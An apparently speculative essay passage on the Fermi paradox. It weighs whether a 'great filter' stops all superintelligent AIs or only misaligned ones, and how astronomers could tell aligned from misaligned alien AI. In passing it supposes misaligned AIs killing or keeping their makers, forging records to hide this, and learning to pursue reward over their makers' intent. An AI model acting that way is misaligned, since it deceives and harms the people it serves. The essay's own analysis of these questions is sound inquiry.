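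Finding the remains of dead civilizations would tell us very little about AI, though it would be a great discovery. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) proposes looking in lunar soil for microscopic debris from past civilizations, since grains that small can drift between the stars. A speck of alien alloy could show that a civilization once had industry, but not whether its members died in a war, whether an AI killed them and then broke down, or whether an aligned AI was destroyed defending them. Even a whole ruined planet might not settle this after a billion years.

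Finding a few very old aligned AIs still in their home systems with their makers would count against a misaligned-only filter, unless we had reason to think they preferred to stay. Under that filter, aligned AIs are free to leave, and a civilization could settle the Galaxy in a few million years, so we would have to be lucky to observe an aligned AI that hadn't left yet.

The sharpest difference between the two AI filters is in the row about expanding machines whose makers survive. To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose that one superintelligence in a hundred is aligned. Suppose also that the all-AI filter lets one AI in a million through, whatever its goals, while the misaligned-only filter lets through every aligned AI and one misaligned AI in a million. If there has been exactly one superintelligence within view, the chance that it is an aligned expander is

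- 0.01 × 0.000001 = 10⁻⁸ under the all-AI filter
- 0.01 × 1 = 10⁻² under the misaligned-only filter

Seeing an aligned expander would favour the misaligned-only filter over the all-AI filter by a million to one. The chance of seeing a misaligned expander is about one in a million under either filter, so seeing one would count heavily against both and would not help us choose between them.

However, we don't know how many superintelligences there have been. If we again treat every order of magnitude over a wide range as equally likely, a larger number of civilizations can offset a stricter filter, and the comparison depends on which kind of AI usually gets through. Aligned AIs make up 1% of those that get through the all-AI filter and practically all of those that get through the misaligned-only filter. A single aligned expander in an otherwise empty sky would then favour the misaligned-only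 filter by only about 100 to 1.

Seeing a single misaligned AI expanding through space, and no aligned ones, would favour the all-AI filter by about 10,000 to 1. Both filters are supposed to stop misaligned AIs, but if the filter stopped only those, about 10,000 aligned AIs should get past it for every misaligned one, and we would have to explain why we saw none of the aligned ones.

### Could we tell an aligned AI from a misaligned one?

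These calculations assume that we could tell which kind of AI we had found, which would be very hard from a distance. An astronomer who detected waste heat could estimate how much power an alien industry uses and how hot its machinery runs. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) points out that the heat alone does not determine how many operations the machines perform or how efficiently. We could infer even less from it about what the operations are for.

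Even if we knew the AI's goal, we would still need to know what its makers wanted. The temple-building machines imagined earlier would look the same to us whether or not their makers had wanted temples.

The obvious substitute is to check whether the makers are still alive. Wilman and colleagues suggest something like this, arguing that if superintelligence requires a major leap beyond our technology, finding signs of it without signs of life would be evidence of a late filter of the kind Garrett proposes. They admit that it may not be obvious how to distinguish signs of superintelligence from signs of more ordinary AI.

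A bigger difficulty is that aligned machines can also be far from living things. An aligned AI might put its factories on lifeless worlds to spare the living ones, or outlive makers who died out from causes it could not prevent. The makers might also have chosen to become software. But a misaligned AI could keep its makers alive as pets or as a source of information, and their planet would still show oxygen and methane. And if the machines were expanding, most of the systems where we saw them would never have had makers.

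Suppose we could find out whether the AI's makers were alive, but their survival matched the AI's alignment only 80% of the time. The finding would then be only modest evidence. In the example where the number of civilizations is unknown, living makers would favour the misaligned-only filter by about 4 to 1 instead of 100 to 1, and missing makers would favour the all-AI filter by about 4 to 1 instead of 10,000 to 1.

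A probe in the Solar System would be much better evidence than a glow around a distant star, because we could take it apart. It might contain its instructions, a history of its makers, or a message from them. An AI could forge all of these, and one that had killed its makers might have good reason to. But we could at least compare the records with what the probe was built to do.

### What AI on Earth can tell us about alien AI

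AI on Earth is far easier to judge. Researchers know what its makers asked for, can put the same question to it thousands of times, and can look inside it. They still disagree about how coherent its goals are and how to measure this, as the dispute over the "hot mess" experiments showed. We should expect to do much worse at judging an AI that we know only from its heat.

Any species that trains machines by reward has to choose what to reward, and its machines may learn to pursue the reward instead of what their makers intended. This problem doesn't depend on human biology, so experiments on Earth can show ways alien AI might fail.

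We can't infer from them how often it does fail, because we have one planet, a handful of leading companies that use similar methods, and no superintelligence yet. Other species might compete less, cooperate better, or build AI in a completely different way. Ellery doubts that today's language models are a likely route to superintelligence, because they lack direct contact with the physical world. Whether or not Ellery is right about our AI, a system trained by controlling machinery might have quite different faults from one trained on text.

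Building an aligned superintelligence would tell us something about how often alignment succeeds, but it would hardly affect the choice between the two filters. If we had been undecided between half of all superintelligences being aligned and only one in a hundred, our success would favour the first by 50 to 1. We would have to adjust that figure because failure might leave nobody to do the calculation. With half of all AIs aligned and a wide range for the number of civilizations, the silence favours the all-AI filter by 1.5 to 1 instead of 1.4 to 1.

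We would learn more from what the AI could do next. Ellery expects people to develop self-copying machines before they can send anything to the stars. If one of these machines reached another star and built a working copy of itself there, we would know that no physical barrier makes such a journey impossible, which would rule out the best candidate for the cause of an all-AI filter. A failed attempt would tell us much less, because the engineers could try again.
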